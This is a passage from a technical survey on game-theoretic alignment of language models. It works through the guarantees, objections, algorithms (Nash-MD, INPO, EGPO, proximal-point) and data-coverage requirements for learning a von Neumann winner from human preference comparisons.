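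A tournament among saved policies is a partial test. Ten policies make 45 pairs, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 1,500 comparisons per pair, or 67,500 in all, put every estimated win rate within 0.05 of its true value with 95% confidence. The developer can then keep the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. But all ten may share a weakness that an eleventh policy would exploit. Training a new policy specifically to beat the candidate is a stronger test. Any rival it finds gives a lower bound on the gap, but failing to find one is still only weak evidence that the gap is small.

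### From penalised scores to win rates

A theorem that bounds the gap by ε promises J(π̂, π′) ≥ 1/2 − ε for the learned policy π̂ and every rival π′. Moving the penalties to the other side gives a promise about plain win rates:

P(π̂ beats π′) ≥ 1/2 − ε + β·KL(π̂, ref) − β·KL(π′, ref).

Against the reference policy, the last term is zero, so π̂ wins at least 1/2 − ε of the time, plus an amount that grows with its KL distance from the reference. If a rival is at the same KL distance from the reference as π̂, the two penalties cancel and π̂ wins at least 1/2 − ε of the time. The guarantee weakens as the rival gets further from the reference.

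If a rival always gives one particular response, its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that response's reference probability. Language models give any one long response a tiny probability. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has probability e^(−100), so the divergence is 100. The table shows the guaranteed win rate for ε = 0.01, leaving out the bonus for π̂'s own divergence.

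| | Rival's KL = 1 | Rival's KL = 10 | Rival's KL = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.0025 | 0.4875 | 0.465 | 0.24 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.39 | none |
| β = 0.1 | 0.39 | none | none |

For the single-response rival, the last term is 0.25 at β = 0.0025, so the policy might lose three comparisons in four to it and still satisfy the theorem. At β = 0.1 the term is 10, and the guarantee is vacuous. The bonus β·KL(π̂, ref) is too small to offset a term that large. Applying the inequality to the reference policy shows that the bonus is at most 1/2 + ε, since no win rate exceeds one.

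The penalised equilibrium can lose to such a rival, so better proofs would not remove this limitation. The fixed-point condition prevents any response from becoming more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. At β = 0.1 that factor is e^10, or about 22,000, so a response with probability e^(−100) under the reference policy has probability at most e^(−90) at equilibrium, even if every annotator prefers it to everything else. A rival that always gives this response wins practically every time against a policy whose gap is zero. Ye and colleagues therefore claim a plain win rate of at least 1/2 − ε only when β is small enough to neglect the penalty.

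### The case for equilibrium as a goal

The basic argument for an equilibrium policy, or von Neumann winner, is that no rival beats it on average and that one exists whatever the preferences are. Much of the further support comes from voting theory. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. A majority puts blue first, but red has the highest Borda score (7 to blue's 6), so a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to their comparisons favours red. If green were not an option, the reward would favour blue. The von Neumann winner is blue in both cases, because removing a response that the equilibrium never gives doesn't change the equilibrium.

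Blue here is a *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other one in a majority vote. When there is one, the von Neumann winner always gives it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this still holds when the learned win rates contain errors, provided each rate stays on the correct side of one half. The narrower the majority, the more comparisons it takes to ensure this. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 comparisons are enough to put a 51% majority on the correct side with 95% confidence.

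These results describe the game without a penalty. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives a result that also holds with a limit on the KL divergence. In its model, each user assigns every response a private value between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average user value any allowed policy could achieve to the average user value the method's policy achieves.

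Let s be the factor by which differences in value enter the logistic function. (Gölz and colleagues write β for it, but it has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) With s = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. For values u and v, the chance that the user picks u over v, minus the chance of the reverse, satisfies

2σ(s(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2s·(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s.

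If u is drawn from the equilibrium policy, v is drawn from the policy with the highest average value, and both sides are averaged over users, the left side is at least zero because no policy beats the equilibrium. So the equilibrium's average value is at least 4ℓ times the highest possible one, and the distortion is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is 1.08 for s = 1, 2.53 for s = 5 and 5.0 for s = 10. The same steps show that, in the game without a penalty, a gap of g lowers the guaranteed average value by at most 4g/s, or 0.04 when g = 0.05 and s = 5.

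Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can achieve lower distortion from one comparison per user. For large s, fitting a single reward can lead to about twice the distortion without a limit on the KL divergence, and to distortion exponential in s with one. This is a good argument for equilibrium over a single reward if the worst case is the main concern. The guarantee is still modest, since a distortion of 2.53 ensures only 39% of the achievable value. The guarantee also assumes that a value of 0.8 means the same for one person as for another.

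### Objections

One complaint is that the equilibrium randomises, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Language models already do this, and without a penalty the equilibrium randomises only when no single response beats all the others. Halpern and colleagues interpret the randomness as representing unresolved disagreement.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that the von Neumann winner randomises too little. It always gives the first of two responses if 50.1% of people prefer that response, and always gives the second if the share falls to 49.9%. Munos and colleagues present smoothness as an advantage of equilibrium, using an example in which the preferences of three groups of people together form a cycle. When the groups' sizes change slightly, the equilibrium probabilities also change slightly, while the policy that maximises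 a fitted reward jumps from one response to another. Both examples are correct, because the equilibrium can jump when a majority flips but otherwise tends to move gradually.

The KL penalty removes the jump. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and a fraction 1/2 + m of people prefer the first, the fixed-point condition reduces to π*(first) = σ(m/β). With a 51% majority, the equilibrium policy gives the first response 52.5% of the time at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 0.01 and 98% at β = 0.0025. However, the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy, not towards the population's split. If the reference policy gives the first response 10% of the time, the equilibrium policy at β = 0.1 gives it 10.9% of the time, although 51% of people prefer it.

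Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to be in some proportion to the share of people who rank it first, whereas the von Neumann winner can give zero probability to a response that 49% of people rank first. But no method that uses only win rates can achieve exact proportionality. If half the population ranks A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half ranks B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, yet half the people in the first population rank A first and nobody in the second does. Kim and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker form of proportionality, based on the range of populations that could have produced the win rates. Shi and colleagues prove a related limit, that no smooth transformation of the win rates can make the equilibrium match the diversity of preferences exactly in general.

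The equilibrium can also depend on which responses are available. If only A and B from the cycle are available, the von Neumann winner always gives A. Adding C gives C half the probability and raises B from zero to 12.5%, because B beats C, even though the preference between A and B has not changed. A learner that has never sampled C will therefore end up with a very different policy.

Duplicates are less of a problem. Halpern and colleagues report that adding an exact copy of a response leaves the equilibrium unaffected, but adding a near-copy can shift it, no matter how similar the two are. If annotators prefer a reworded version of A to A itself 50.1% of the time, and the two do equally well against everything else, the new version takes all of A's probability. But if the original equilibrium was unique and the two versions are similar enough, their combined probability is about what A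 had before, so users notice little. A KL penalty also favours answers that the reference policy already gave often, counting all wordings of an answer together.

The objection about minorities is harder to answer, because collecting more comparisons does not help. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, the exact equilibrium without a penalty is to always answer A, so the 40% never get the answer they prefer. Horwitz and colleagues make the more general point that a response some people love and others hate can have the same average win rate as one that everyone finds acceptable. They replace the average in the game with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The modified game still has a unique equilibrium, and they report better safety results with no statistically significant loss in win rate. However, the developer has to choose the risk measure, and that choice determines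 whose bad outcomes count most.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) keeps the average but applies it within groups. Its policy may give different users different responses, and it guarantees that no fixed distribution of responses beats the policy by much within any of a list of possibly overlapping groups. In the 60–40 example, both sides get what they prefer if the groups match the disagreement and the system knows who belongs to which. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, this approach reduced the distortion in the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08.

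Guaranteeing the same accuracy for a small group as for the whole population takes more data, because the error bound of Brodkey and colleagues depends on the number of comparisons from that group. A group that makes up a tenth of users needs ten times as many comparisons in total. For one prompt with four responses, ten groups, 95% confidence and no effective KL limit, a million comparisons guarantee a gap of at most 0.024 for the whole population and 0.077 for a group of that size.

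## Computing the equilibrium when preferences are already known

Theorems about solving a known game are stated in terms of the number of policy updates. Each update uses, for each possible response, the probability that it beats the current policy. Most of these theorems assume that these probabilities are known exactly, and a few allow noise, but most of the papers do not determine how many comparisons are needed to obtain the probabilities.

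### One update by hand

The simplest method repeatedly replaces the policy with its best reply. In the A, B, C cycle (A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.8, C beats A with 0.6), this never converges, because the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A.

*Mirror descent* takes smaller steps. The next policy is the one that maximises

η·P(π beats π_t) − KL(π, π_t),

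where π_t is the current policy and η the step size. The solution multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends on its win rate, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a) · exp(η·P(a beats π_t)).

The opponent is the current policy, so this is a form of *self-play*. The table shows one update with η = 2, starting from a policy that gives each response with probability 1/3.

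| | Probability | Win rate against π_t | Factor exp(2 × win rate) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 0.600 | 3.32 | 40.3% |
| B | 33.3% | 0.467 | 2.54 | 30.9% |
| C | 33.3% | 0.433 | 2.38 | 28.9% |

The equilibrium without a penalty gives C half the time, so the update has moved C's probability in the wrong direction. But A is now more common, and C beats A, so by the second update C's win rate (0.448) has passed B's (0.425).

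With a KL penalty, the update also pulls the policy towards the reference policy:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(a)^(ηβ) · exp(η·P(a beats π_t)).

If ηβ = 1, the current policy drops out and the update is the full best reply. Smaller steps keep more of the current policy.

### Why the current policy circles

Without a penalty, mirror descent drifts away from an equilibrium that uses every response. Let m(a) be P(a beats π_t) − 1/2, the margin by which a beats the current policy. Substituting the update into the KL divergence gives

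KL(π*, π_{t+1}) = KL(π*, π_t) + ln Σ π_t(a)·exp(η·m(a)).

A policy ties with itself, so the average margin under π_t is zero. Because the exponential is convex, the last term is then at least zero. In the worked update, the distance from equilibrium rises from 0.124 to 0.135. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium with η = 2, the policy circles the equilibrium about once every 26 updates, and its deviation slightly more than doubles each time.

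The average of the policies still approximates the equilibrium. Over T updates, the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's changes by ηT times the difference between their win rates against the average policy. If the policy circles and the ratio returns to roughly where it started, the two win rates must be nearly equal. This holds for every pair of responses, so no response beats the average policy by much. The standard bound on the average policy's gap is ln K/(ηT) + η/8 for K responses. With three responses, η = 0.04 and about 5,500 updates, the bound is 0.01. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) credits the convergence result for the average to Freund and Schapire (1999) and the divergence result for the last policy to Bailey and Piliouras (2018).

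Iterative RLHF can also circle if the developer keeps resetting the reference policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, under rock-paper-scissors preferences, a policy starting near the equilibrium keeps oscillating when each round is anchored only to the latest model. Anchoring more strongly to a fixed reference model stabilises the process.

The anchor's effect depends on the step size η. In the A, B, C game with β = 0.1 and η = 2, mirror descent gets about 16% closer to the regularized equilibrium with each update, again by linear approximation. With β = 0.01 and the same step size, it moves about 1% further away with each update. Reducing η to 0.5 while keeping β = 0.01 makes it converge, but halving the distance takes about 220 updates. A weak penalty therefore makes the game slow to solve by this method even when the preferences are known perfectly.

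### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues change the opponent. Their method, Nash-MD, first forms a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

mix_t(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(a)^(ηβ),

and then takes a mirror-descent step from the mixture, with win rates measured against the mixture:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ mix_t(a) · exp(η·P(a beats mix_t)).

Penalised mirror descent starts each update from the same mixture but measures win rates against π_t. In the example, with β = 0.1 and η = 2, the two methods give similar policies after two updates from the uniform policy. Mirror descent gives A, B and C probabilities of 46.6%, 26.8% and 26.6%, and Nash-MD gives them 46.5%, 27.2% and 26.3%.

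The proof rests on one inequality, which holds at every update:

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ)·KL(π*, π_t) + 2η².

The pull of the penalty shrinks the distance by a fraction ηβ, while the step itself can add up to 2η². With a constant step the distance levels off at up to 2η/β. If the step shrinks as η_t = 2/(β(t+2)), the distance goes to zero:

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T + 1)).

This bound applies to the last policy, so the developer can discard the earlier ones. Its constant does not depend on the number of responses or on how small their reference probabilities are, which is unusual among these results. But the number of updates needed rises steeply as β falls. Guaranteeing a policy within 0.01 of equilibrium takes about 80,000 updates at β = 0.1 and 8 million at β = 0.01. The bound is also very loose for easy games. In the A, B, C game at β = 0.1, the initial policy is only 0.085 from equilibrium,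 and the bound stays above that for about 9,400 updates.

The theorem assumes exact win rates and a separate probability for each response. With a language model, normalising the geometric mixture over whole responses would require a sum over all possible texts, so the practical version samples from an approximation. It also takes gradient steps on a network and keeps the mixing weight fixed, while in the theorem the weight on the reference policy falls as 2/(t+2), to about 2% after 100 updates.

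Munos and colleagues tested the practical version on text summarization, with a large language model as the judge. The policy trained with a mixing weight of 0.125 beat plain self-play 59% of the time and the policy trained only against the reference policy 84% of the time. It also beat a reward-based baseline 60% of the time, but they caution against reading much into this because the two methods learned from different preference and reward models.

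### Learning from pairs of responses

Nash-MD and mirror descent both require a win rate for every response. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, remove this requirement with a loss that uses only the winner and loser of each comparison. Their method, INPO, starts from penalised mirror descent. For any two responses a and b, define

h(π, a, b) = ln(π(a)/π(b)) − ηβ·ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) − (1 − ηβ)·ln(π_t(a)/π_t(b)).

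(Zhang and colleagues write the step size as 1/η; the formulas here use η for it, as elsewhere.) The mirror-descent update is the only policy for which h(π, a, b) equals η times the difference between the two responses' win rates against π_t. INPO instead samples pairs of responses from π_t, obtains one comparison for each pair, and minimises the average of

(h(π, winner, loser) − η/2)².

A constant target of η/2 can recover the win rates because least squares averages over wins and losses. A beats B 90% of the time, so if this were the only pair, the loss would push h towards 0.9 × η/2 − 0.1 × η/2 = 0.4η. But h is the difference between A's score and B's score, and the same scores must also fit the comparisons with C. Under the uniform policy, least squares therefore fits the average result of each response against all its opponents, which gives a difference between A and B of (0.600 − 0.467)η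 = 0.133η, as in the hand-worked update.

This argument requires both responses to be drawn independently from the current policy, so that each response is compared with others in proportion to their probability under that policy. It also requires enough comparisons to determine the minimum of the loss, since the equivalence holds for the loss averaged over unlimited data.

INPO's guarantee for the last policy is

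KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 32C² / (β²(T + 1)), where C = max(Bβ, 1).

Here B is an assumed limit on how far any response's log-probability can move from its value under the reference policy. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, object that nobody has verified this assumption. It holds for exact updates when training starts at the reference policy and ηβ is at most 1. Before rescaling, each update then averages win rates divided by β into the log-probabilities, so B can be 1/β and C is 1. The objection still applies to a network that only approximates the updates. INPO also has a bound on the average policy's duality gap, which falls as 1/√T.

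The version that Zhang and colleagues ran differs from the one they analysed. For each prompt they generated eight responses, used eleven comparisons to pick a best and a worst, and trained on that pair if the best beat the worst. Such a pair is not two independent draws, so the least-squares argument no longer applies exactly. They also ran only three updates, which gives a bound of 6.4/β². For any β below 3, this is larger than 2/β, the maximum possible distance.

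The experiment is better evidence for INPO as a training method than the theorem is. An 8-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a language model compares answers with reference answers. The baseline was iterative direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons under the Bradley-Terry assumption, and it scored 28.5% with the same preference model as judge. With a Bradley-Terry reward model supplying the comparisons, INPO still scored 37.6% against 28.3%. Most of the gain over DPO therefore doesn't depend on a general preference model. (INPO draws its responses from the current policy and has no mechanism for seeking out informative ones.)

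Several related methods from 2024 keep the win rate in the update. SPO and SPPO, both forms of self-play preference optimization, are designed for the game without a KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues list them as needing on the order of 1/ε² updates, with a guarantee only for the average policy. SPPO estimates win rates by comparing the sampled responses with one another, so the number of comparisons grows quadratically with the number of responses. Eight responses make 28 pairs, whereas INPO's tournament uses eleven comparisons.

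Direct Nash optimization (DNO) computes each response's win rate against the current policy, then fits the next policy with a likelihood objective. It too converges on average. Its practical variant, DNO-Prct, uses the DPO objective instead, making it effectively an online version of DPO, so DNO's convergence theorem doesn't cover it. According to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), the largest run of DNO-Prct used six iterations and brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a 33% length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, which also served as the annotator.

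### Extragradient and optimistic updates

Mirror descent circles because the win rates are slightly out of date by the time the policy has moved. An *extragradient* method corrects for this with a trial step. In EGPO, the update from Zhou and colleagues, the learner first computes the ordinary penalised update and calls the result π_{t+½}. It then goes back to π_t and repeats the update with win rates against the trial policy:

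π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(a)^(ηβ) · exp(η·P(a beats π_{t+½})).

When the policy is on a circle around the equilibrium, updating it with the win rates at π_t moves it along the circle, while using the win rates one step ahead also moves it slightly inwards. In the A, B, C game with β = 0.01 and η = 2, where mirror descent moves away from the equilibrium, the extragradient update brings the policy about 5% closer each time. Each extragradient update requires two sets of win rates.

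With exact win rates, EGPO's distance from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per update, which is much faster than 1/T. If the win rates contain independent noise with variance parameter σ², the expected distance after T updates satisfies

E[KL(π*, π_T)] ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π*, π_0) + 4σ²·ln(3K)/β.

Noise doesn't change the speed of convergence, but it limits how close the updates get to the equilibrium. With three responses, β = 0.1 and no noise, about 150 updates reduce the distance to the equilibrium to 0.01, whereas the Nash-MD bound guarantees this only after 80,000 updates.

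That advantage depends on the number of possible responses, K, because the theorem requires a step size of at most 1/(β + 2K + 1). With a million responses and β = 0.1, the distance is guaranteed to halve only after about 14 million updates. There are far more than a million possible texts of even a few dozen words, so the theorem gives no useful rate for a language model.

Zhou and colleagues do avoid a practical problem with INPO, which has to minimise a loss to completion before each update. A single gradient step on their loss reproduces the theoretical update when every response has its own parameter. The loss needs pairs drawn uniformly from all responses, but uniformly random text is mostly gibberish. For language models, they instead sampled from the current policy at a high temperature, choosing each token from the ten most likely. Their 2-billion-parameter model beat its reference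 policy 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD, and won 53% to 56% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD.

They also report that another method did worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD head to head, and they interpret this as non-transitive preference. Win rates between whole policies can be non-transitive even if preferences between single responses are transitive, as with non-transitive dice, so the result is not evidence of cycles among responses.

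*Optimistic* multiplicative weights gets a similar correction without a second set of win rates by reusing the previous update's win rates for the trial step. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that its last policy converges to an equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty, which avoids the bias that a penalty introduces. After an initial phase of circling, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update.

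The conditions are demanding, though, because win rates must be exact and some equilibrium must give every response a positive probability. A single response that always loses violates the second condition, and a language model can produce many such responses. The bound on the length of the circling phase grows as the sixth power of 1/p, where p is the smallest equilibrium probability. For the A, B, C game, p is 0.125, so (1/p)^6 is about 260,000. Chen and colleagues describe the sixth-power bound as a large improvement over earlier bounds, which were exponential in 1/p.

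*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the last policy produced by ordinary mirror descent converges at a rate that adapts to the structure of the preferences. To get this rate, the developer must set the step size using a measure of that structure, which they would have to know or estimate.

### Proximal-point methods

Since a strong penalty makes self-play stable, one remedy is to add a temporary penalty and keep moving its anchor. A *proximal-point* method solves a sequence of games, each with an extra penalty of weight β/η for leaving the previous solution π_k. The original penalty stays in place, so the solutions still approach the original regularized equilibrium. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that

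KL(π*, π_k) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k) · KL(π*, π_0) + 2e/β²,

where e measures how inexactly the learner solves each game. At β = 0.1 and η = 1, the total penalty in each game is 0.2, and six games reduce the first term tenfold. At η = 0.1 the total penalty is 1.1, which makes each game much easier, but the same reduction takes 48 games.

Within each game, the learner improves the policy by *self-play policy gradient*. It samples two responses from the current policy, obtains one comparison, and adjusts the network's parameters to make the winner more likely, with a correction for the penalties. When the method runs without the moving anchor, its convergence proof requires β to be above a threshold. For one prompt with a separate parameter per response, the threshold depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy assigns to any response. Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether the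 condition is necessary or a limit of their proof. In their synthetic experiments, every earlier method they tested, including EGPO, sometimes moved away from equilibrium during training.

The proximal version has no such threshold, and its proof allows policies whose parameters each affect many responses. The proof still assumes a regularity condition under which a small gradient implies a small gap, up to an approximation error. This condition has been verified for policies with separate parameters for each response and for a restricted class of other policies that isn't known to include language models.

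| Method | Policy covered | Updates needed for error ε | Noise in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | Average | Order 1/ε² | No |
| Nash-MD, INPO | Last | Order 1/(β²ε) | No |
| EGPO | Last | Order ln(1/ε)/(ηβ), with η at most 1/(β + 2K + 1) | Yes, down to a floor |
| Optimistic weights | Last | Order ln(1/ε) after the circling phase | No |
| Proximal self-play | Last | Order 1/ε for one prompt, up to 1/ε² for many | Yes, with growing batches |

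(For Nash-MD, INPO and EGPO the error is the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium. For the others it is a gap in the game they solve.)

Nash Prox, the version for language models, replaces the sequence of separate games with a single moving anchor, an average of the network's past weights. The proof doesn't cover this change. In a test on a 4-billion-parameter model, with another language model as judge, Nash Prox beat online identity preference optimization (IPO) 56% of the time and online DPO 53%. Online IPO is essentially the same self-play without the moving anchor, so the comparison with it isolates the anchor's effect fairly well. Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO and Nash-MD out of the language-model test because each configuration would have taken about a thousand GPU-hours.

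### What the updates cost in comparisons

Nan and colleagues measure each response's win rate directly, by comparing the response with k fresh responses from the current policy and taking the share it wins. Suppose one update uses 1,000 prompts with eight responses each. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating all 8,000 win rates to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 2,536 comparisons per response, or about 20 million for the update. INPO's tournament would use 11,000 comparisons on the same batch because it doesn't estimate individual win rates.

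EGPO's theorem can require very many comparisons when win rates are measured rather than known exactly. With k comparisons per response, the variance parameter σ² is 1/(4k). Suppose the target in the A, B, C game at β = 0.1 is an expected equilibrium gap of 0.05, with half the allowed error assigned to noise and half to unfinished convergence. The theorem then requires about 92,000 comparisons per win rate and 415 updates. Each update uses six win rates, so the total is about 230 million comparisons. Estimating the three pairwise preferences once and solving the estimated game achieves the same gap with 2,874 comparisons, at 95% confidence. Much of the difference comes from loose constants, and much from collecting new comparisons at every update instead of reusing old ones.

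Gradient methods can need fewer comparisons than measuring every win rate, because the noise in single comparisons partly cancels over a batch. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that, for one prompt with a separate parameter per response, such a method needs on the order of 1/ε updates. The batches must grow in proportion to the update number, since the best reply that defines the gap shifts as the policy changes. The total number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the number of updates, which makes it of order 1/ε². With many prompts, the bounds rise to order 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons, because rare responses can produce very large gradients. By these bounds, a tenfold smaller gap takes about 10,000 times as many comparisons. The number of comparisons returns to order 1/ε² under a stronger condition on the reference policy, which limits how rare its rarest response can be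 on average over prompts.

Among the methods in the table, only proximal self-play has a proved count of comparisons. Munos and colleagues take the preference model as given, Zhang and colleagues leave a finite-sample analysis to future work, and Zhou and colleagues bound the effect of noise without converting it into comparisons. Nan and colleagues, whose algorithm adds exploration, also account for the comparisons each update uses. The constants in Tiapkin and colleagues' count can depend on β and on the smallest reference probability, which may be e^(−100) or less for a long response. Their theorem therefore shows how the number of comparisons grows as ε shrinks, but does not give a usable number for a language model.

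## Learning the equilibrium from a fixed set of comparisons

In the *offline* setting, the learner trains on a single dataset collected in advance. The guarantees possible in this setting depend on *coverage*, meaning how well the comparisons represent the pairs of responses that determine a policy's quality.

Suppose one pair makes up 1% of a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, but half of the pairs that arise when a policy meets its strongest rival. The dataset has 100 comparisons of that pair, which by Hoeffding's inequality is enough to estimate its win rate to within 0.14 with 95% confidence. If all 10,000 comparisons were of that pair, the error would be 0.014. The ratio of the two shares, here 50, measures how under-represented the pair is in the data, and it is infinite if the pair never occurs in the dataset.

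A function class can soften this, because comparisons of some pairs carry information about others. Theorems therefore often define coverage through prediction errors. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio, over all pairs of candidate preference functions in the class, of their squared disagreement on the pairs of responses that matter to their average squared disagreement on the data. If it is small, candidates that agree on the data also agree on the responses that matter.

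### A rival missing from the data

Data that cover only the best policy are enough when preferences come from a single reward and the learner is cautious about everything else, but they are not enough in a game. Suppose a dataset holds a million comparisons between two responses, X and Y, each of which wins half the time, and no comparisons involving a third response, Z. The table gives two sets of preferences that fit these data equally well.

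| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 50% | 50% |
| X beats Z | 70% | 0% |
| Y beats Z | 0% | 70% |

Without a KL penalty, always answering X is an equilibrium in World 1, and always answering Y is one in World 2. X and Y each make up half the data, so the equilibrium policy is well covered in both worlds. But the learner can't tell which world it is in. If it always answers X in World 2, it loses to Z every time. An even mixture of X and Y loses to Z 65% of the time in either world. The best hedge answers X and Y with probability 2/7 each and Z with probability 3/7, and it still loses to its strongest rival 58.6% of the time.

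The basic reason to iterate is that five comparisons of X and Z would almost settle which world the learner is in, while another million comparisons of X and Y would not help. If X wins any of the five, the learner is in World 1. In that world, X loses all five only 0.24% of the time.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove an impossibility theorem of this kind. They construct two problems that differ only in the true preferences and give the learner a function class containing just those two possibilities. In both problems, some equilibrium policy gives no response more than twice as often as the policy that generated the data. Even so, for every dataset size and every algorithm, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the problems. They score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so this is an equilibrium gap of 1/32, and the strongest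 rival wins at least 53.1% of the time on average. (The X, Y, Z game meets the same conditions, with an equilibrium gap of 0.086.)

The theorem concerns the game without a KL penalty. With a penalty, and data from the reference policy, neither player can give a response that the reference policy never gives, so such a response can't harm the learned policy. Responses that the reference policy gives very rarely can still harm it, and the later bounds are looser because of them.

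### Unilateral coverage

The dataset lacked comparisons between the equilibrium policy and Z. *Unilateral coverage* requires the data to cover the equilibrium policy against every rival, which includes every way one player can deviate while the other stays at equilibrium. Huang and colleagues credit the condition to Cui and Du, who introduced it in 2022 for offline two-player zero-sum games. Earlier impossibility results in that literature did not carry over directly to preference games, because the games they used lacked the symmetry of a preference game, in which swapping the players swaps the win rates.

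In World 1, comparing X with Y and X with Z is enough to establish that X is an equilibrium, because X wins at least half the time against each. It doesn't matter how Y and Z compare with each other. With 100 responses and an equilibrium that always gives the same one, unilateral coverage requires 99 pairs, while covering every pair requires 4,950. This saving disappears when the equilibrium mixes many responses. In the earlier A, B, C cycle, for example, unilateral coverage requires all three pairs.

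A developer can't check the condition in advance, because it depends on the equilibrium policy that training is supposed to find. In World 2, the condition requires comparisons of Y with both X and Z, so a dataset of X–Y and X–Z comparisons would lack the necessary Y–Z comparisons.

The KL penalty makes the condition formally stricter, because the regularized equilibrium gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce. In World 1, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that is uniform over the three responses, the equilibrium probabilities of X, Y and Z are about 64%, 13% and 22%. The win rate between Y and Z now has a small effect on the outcome, but the coverage coefficient is infinite if the data contain no comparisons of the two and the function class allows any win rate for that pair.

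### Optimising against the worst plausible preferences

*Pessimism* is the standard way of handling poorly covered responses. The learner assumes the least favourable preferences that the data still allow. Ye and colleagues apply it to the penalised preference game in three steps:

1. Fit a preference function by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the candidate that makes the observed comparisons most probable.
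2. Keep every candidate whose predictions on the dataset are close to those of the fitted function, with a sum of squared differences of at most b²/2.
3. Choose the policy with the best penalised score when both the rival and the preference function, picked from the candidates kept, are as unfavourable as possible.

If the data from World 1 without a penalty contain X–Y and X–Z comparisons but none of Y and Z, the fitted function might wrongly predict that Y beats Z. Always answering Y would then be an equilibrium of the fitted game, since X and Y tie, but Z actually beats Y every time. The pessimistic learner avoids this mistake because it also keeps a candidate in which Y loses to Z.

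Let N be the number of candidates in the function class and set b² = 2 ln(N/δ). (Ye and colleagues write β for b.) Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy satisfies

gap(π̂) ≤ 4b·√(C/n).

The factor b sets how far a candidate may differ from the fit before the learner discards it. It must be large enough that the learner keeps the true preference function, so it grows with the number of candidates and the confidence required, but only as the square root of a logarithm. C is the coverage coefficient for the equilibrium policy against the rival policy that the data cover worst. The 1/√n factor comes from estimation, as in Hoeffding's inequality. The coefficient β enters only through the equilibrium and the definition of the gap.

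Solving for n gives

n ≥ 32·C·ln(N/δ)/ε².

In the A, B, C cycle with β = 0.01, suppose the function class allows 100 possible values for each of the three win rates, which makes a million candidates, and the learner draws both responses uniformly at random. Then C is about 1.75, and the general theorem requires about 377,000 comparisons for a gap of 0.05 with 95% confidence. Estimating the three win rates directly took 2,874. The theorem is about 130 times looser here, partly because a third of the random pairs consist of two identical responses, but mostly because its proof must hold for any function class.

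Taking the worst case over all rivals is also stricter than necessary. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues prove a refined bound in which C may refer to any single rival that the data cover well. The bound then adds a term for how much weaker that rival is than the strongest one under the pessimistic estimate. This helps in World 1 when Y–Z comparisons are missing, because the data still cover the equilibrium policy against X.

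The third step is hard to carry out with a language model because it requires searching over policies, rivals and preference functions all at once. A second version of the algorithm instead subtracts an uncertainty bonus from each predicted win rate. Ye and colleagues consider this version easier to approximate in practice, but it needs an uncertainty estimate for every pair of responses, and its bound has a larger coverage coefficient.

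### Coverage for language models

Ye and colleagues doubt that C is small enough for the theorem to be useful for language models. They cite a report by Bai and colleagues that during RLHF the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the initial model averages more than e^25, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it on 15,000 prompts, treating the larger model as the source of data for training the smaller one. This means a typical response is around 10^198 times as probable under one model as under the other.

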